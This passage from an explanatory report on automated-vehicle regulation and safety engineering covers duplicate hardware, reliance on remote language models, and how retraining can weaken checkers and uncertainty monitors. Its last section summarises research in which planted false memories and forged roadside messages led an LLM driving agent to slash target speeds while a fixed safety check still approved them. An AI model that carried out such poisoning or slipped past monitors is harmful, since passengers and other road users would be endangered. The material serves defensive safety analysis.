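In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that many of these standards assume a human driver. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary scheme for evaluating automated vehicles, but the agency has withdrawn it, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. Recent proposals mostly remove obstacles to automated vehicles. For example, NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles*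 (2026) would excuse cars without manual controls from displaying the selected gear.

Just Auto reports that NHTSA is developing performance rules and will use its powers over defective systems in the meantime. A company can therefore sell a car without an overseer, but may have to recall the car if it proves unsafe. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on the safety case and remote assistance. Comments are open until July 2027. States can add restrictions, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

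Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, automated vehicles are meant to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but the technical requirements are left to later regulations. In 2025 the government planned to have the whole regulatory system in place in the second half of 2027, and to allow pilot services before then under a separate permit scheme.

China's standard will cover Level 3 cars, in which a person must take over when asked, and Level 4 cars, which need no such person within their operational design domain. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard will build on the global regulation with more detailed technical requirements. Drafting finished in June, according to 王's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), which also mentions standardised test scenarios.

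### Duplicate hardware

A fallback controller is useful only if it still has power, sensors and brakes after the main system fails. In an ordinary car, the driver provides much of this backup, because they can still brake with the pedal when the power assistance fails. A car without pedals needs second braking and steering systems, each with a separate power supply. It also needs a second computer and enough working sensors to find a safe place to stop.

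The backup brakes can be weaker than the main ones, but the checker has to allow for that. If they slow the car at 2 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², stopping from 14 m/s takes 49 m instead of 24.5 m. A checker that assumes the main brakes will work would let the car get too close to the truck for the backup brakes to stop it in time. Engineers can make the car always keep the longer distance, which would be awkward in city traffic, or they can argue that the main brakes will almost never fail just as a truck appears, and design the car to slow down as soon as they fail.

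The cost per mile depends on how far the car drives. If the duplicate hardware adds $10,000, it costs about 3 cents a mile in a robotaxi that covers 300,000 miles and about 7 cents a mile in a private car that covers 150,000, and the private buyer pays the full amount upfront. Development costs are also higher per car for small fleets. A €30 million development bill comes to €20,000 a car when a company makes 1,500 cars, and €200 a car when it makes 150,000. Robotaxi companies therefore have a stronger reason than private buyers to pay for hardware they may seldom need, but the European limit keeps their costs per car high.

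Extra computers and sensors also use energy. If they draw 500 watts in a car averaging 25 km/h, they add 2 kWh per 100 km. An electric car that otherwise uses 16 kWh would lose about 11 percent of its range.

### Depending on a connection

A large language model can run on a distant server instead, but then the car needs a network connection. The European rules require manufacturers to analyse the loss of that connection, and authorities to test connection problems. For valet parking, the manufacturer must ensure that any outside information the car relies on is available and secure. A manufacturer can do this in a car park with its own transmitters, where a car at 30 km/h can stop in less than 9 m, but not in every tunnel and on every rural road.

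The car therefore has to be safe without the remote model. For example, the model can suggest a way round a blockage, but the car must treat a missing reply as a refusal. Even then, an outage could leave many cars waiting behind obstacles at once. Britain has suggested possible new UN requirements for how a system should behave when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive.

### Updates that undermine the checker

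Retraining the driving network doesn't affect the basic Simplex proof, which assumes nothing about the network's choices. Checkers used in practice often do make assumptions about those choices. Suppose a checker leaves 0.3 m of clearance around obstacles because the car has always stayed within 0.2 m of the network's paths. A new network plans sharper bends, and the car now strays up to 0.5 m from them. The car can then hit an obstacle while following a path that the unchanged checker approved.

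A monitor that looks for signs of uncertainty can fail in a similar way. If retraining makes the network more confident in its mistakes, the old alarm threshold no longer catches them. Engineers can reduce these risks by writing down each assumption and checking it while the car drives. In the first example, the car could slow down whenever it strays more than 0.2 m from its path.

A learned overseer needs its own tests whenever engineers retrain it. As in the earlier calculation, they need about 3,000 hazards without a miss to show that it misses at most one in 1,000. They need about 3 million checks of safe paths without a rejection to show that it wrongly rejects at most one in a million. At ten checks a second, that is 83 hours of driving, but successive checks show almost the same scene, so they need much more driving than that.

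Recorded drives can supply many of these cases, but only for situations the old driver reached. A new driver may choose different gaps and lanes, so the new driver and its overseer also need closed-loop tests together. If engineers adjust the overseer until it passes a stored set of hazards, they need new hazards for the final test.

The number of version combinations also grows quickly. If a driving network and three learned overseers can each run their current or previous version, there are 16 combinations. It is simpler to test and release all four as one set. A rented model on a server makes this harder, because its supplier could change the model while the car's own software version stayed the same. The carmaker would need a contract that fixes the model's version.

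All this makes frequent updates expensive. Yu and colleagues, who drafted the safety case for SimLingo, note that safety cases take a lot of resources to create and are hard to maintain. The Netherlands has proposed that UN rules regulate how companies manage AI, including its data, testing and changes, so that a model update would not need a new approval. Companies could then fix faults sooner, but authorities would rely more on companies' procedures and less on their own tests of the product.

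Monitoring after an update can reveal trouble before crashes accumulate. A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested warning signs on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by the distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash looked riskier than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88 percent of the time (a score of 0.883). A company could compare these distances before and after an update, but they would not reveal a car that ignores a closed lane.

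Some agents change without an update, because they remember past events or add to their own rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's essential requirements. The Act leaves most requirements for approved vehicles to vehicle law, so this conclusion doesn't apply directly to those vehicles. But an assessor would face the same difficulty with an overseer that learns on the road, since the tested version would no longer be the one in use. Engineers could freeze the overseer's memory between releases and test new entries before adding them.

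### How false information spreads

Unlike a random fault, an attacker can choose the worst moment to strike. An attacker can also target every agent with the same false information, so low failure rates in ordinary tests are little evidence of security.

*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) analyses a design with two AI agents. A Personal Agent interprets the passenger's wishes and remembers their preferences. A Driving Strategy Agent combines those wishes with traffic information to propose actions, such as a target speed or a lane change. Each link can pass on false information. If the Personal Agent stores a false preference, the Driving Strategy Agent treats it as real and builds a sensible-looking plan on it.

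They demonstrated this with the language model Llama 3.1. In one test they planted a memory that the vehicle should not exceed about 45 km/h because of minor internal problems. Across eight situations, some urgent, target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h. In another test, a false roadside message announced a lower speed limit for maintenance. Two target speeds of about 90 km/h fell to 36 and 54 km/h, and one on a residential street fell from 45 to 9 km/h.

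The design ends in a fixed safety check that enforces rules such as limits on acceleration and distances to obstacles. It has no memory to corrupt and doesn't interpret language, so persuasive messages can't override its rules. Eslami and Yu also want it to take over when the agents respond too slowly. But the check approved all the reduced speeds because they broke no physical limit. A car doing 36 km/h on a road where others do 90 is still a hazard, since the driver behind closes the gap at 15 m/s.

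The check also can't correct false sensor data. If a forged lidar return shows an obstacle that isn't there, and the check receives the same data as the agents, it will approve unnecessary braking. Giving the check its own sensors helps, as it does against ordinary faults.

A monitoring agent could compare a reported speed limit with the map and other traffic, and flag a plan that makes no sense. Eslami and Yu leave the design of such an agent to future research and warn that it could give attackers another target. They recommend giving any such agent little authority, isolating its memory and tools, and never letting it override the fixed check. It would be safest if the agent's warnings could only make the check stricter. An attacker who fooled the agent then couldn't use it to get a dangerous path approved, but could still use it to slow or stop the car.
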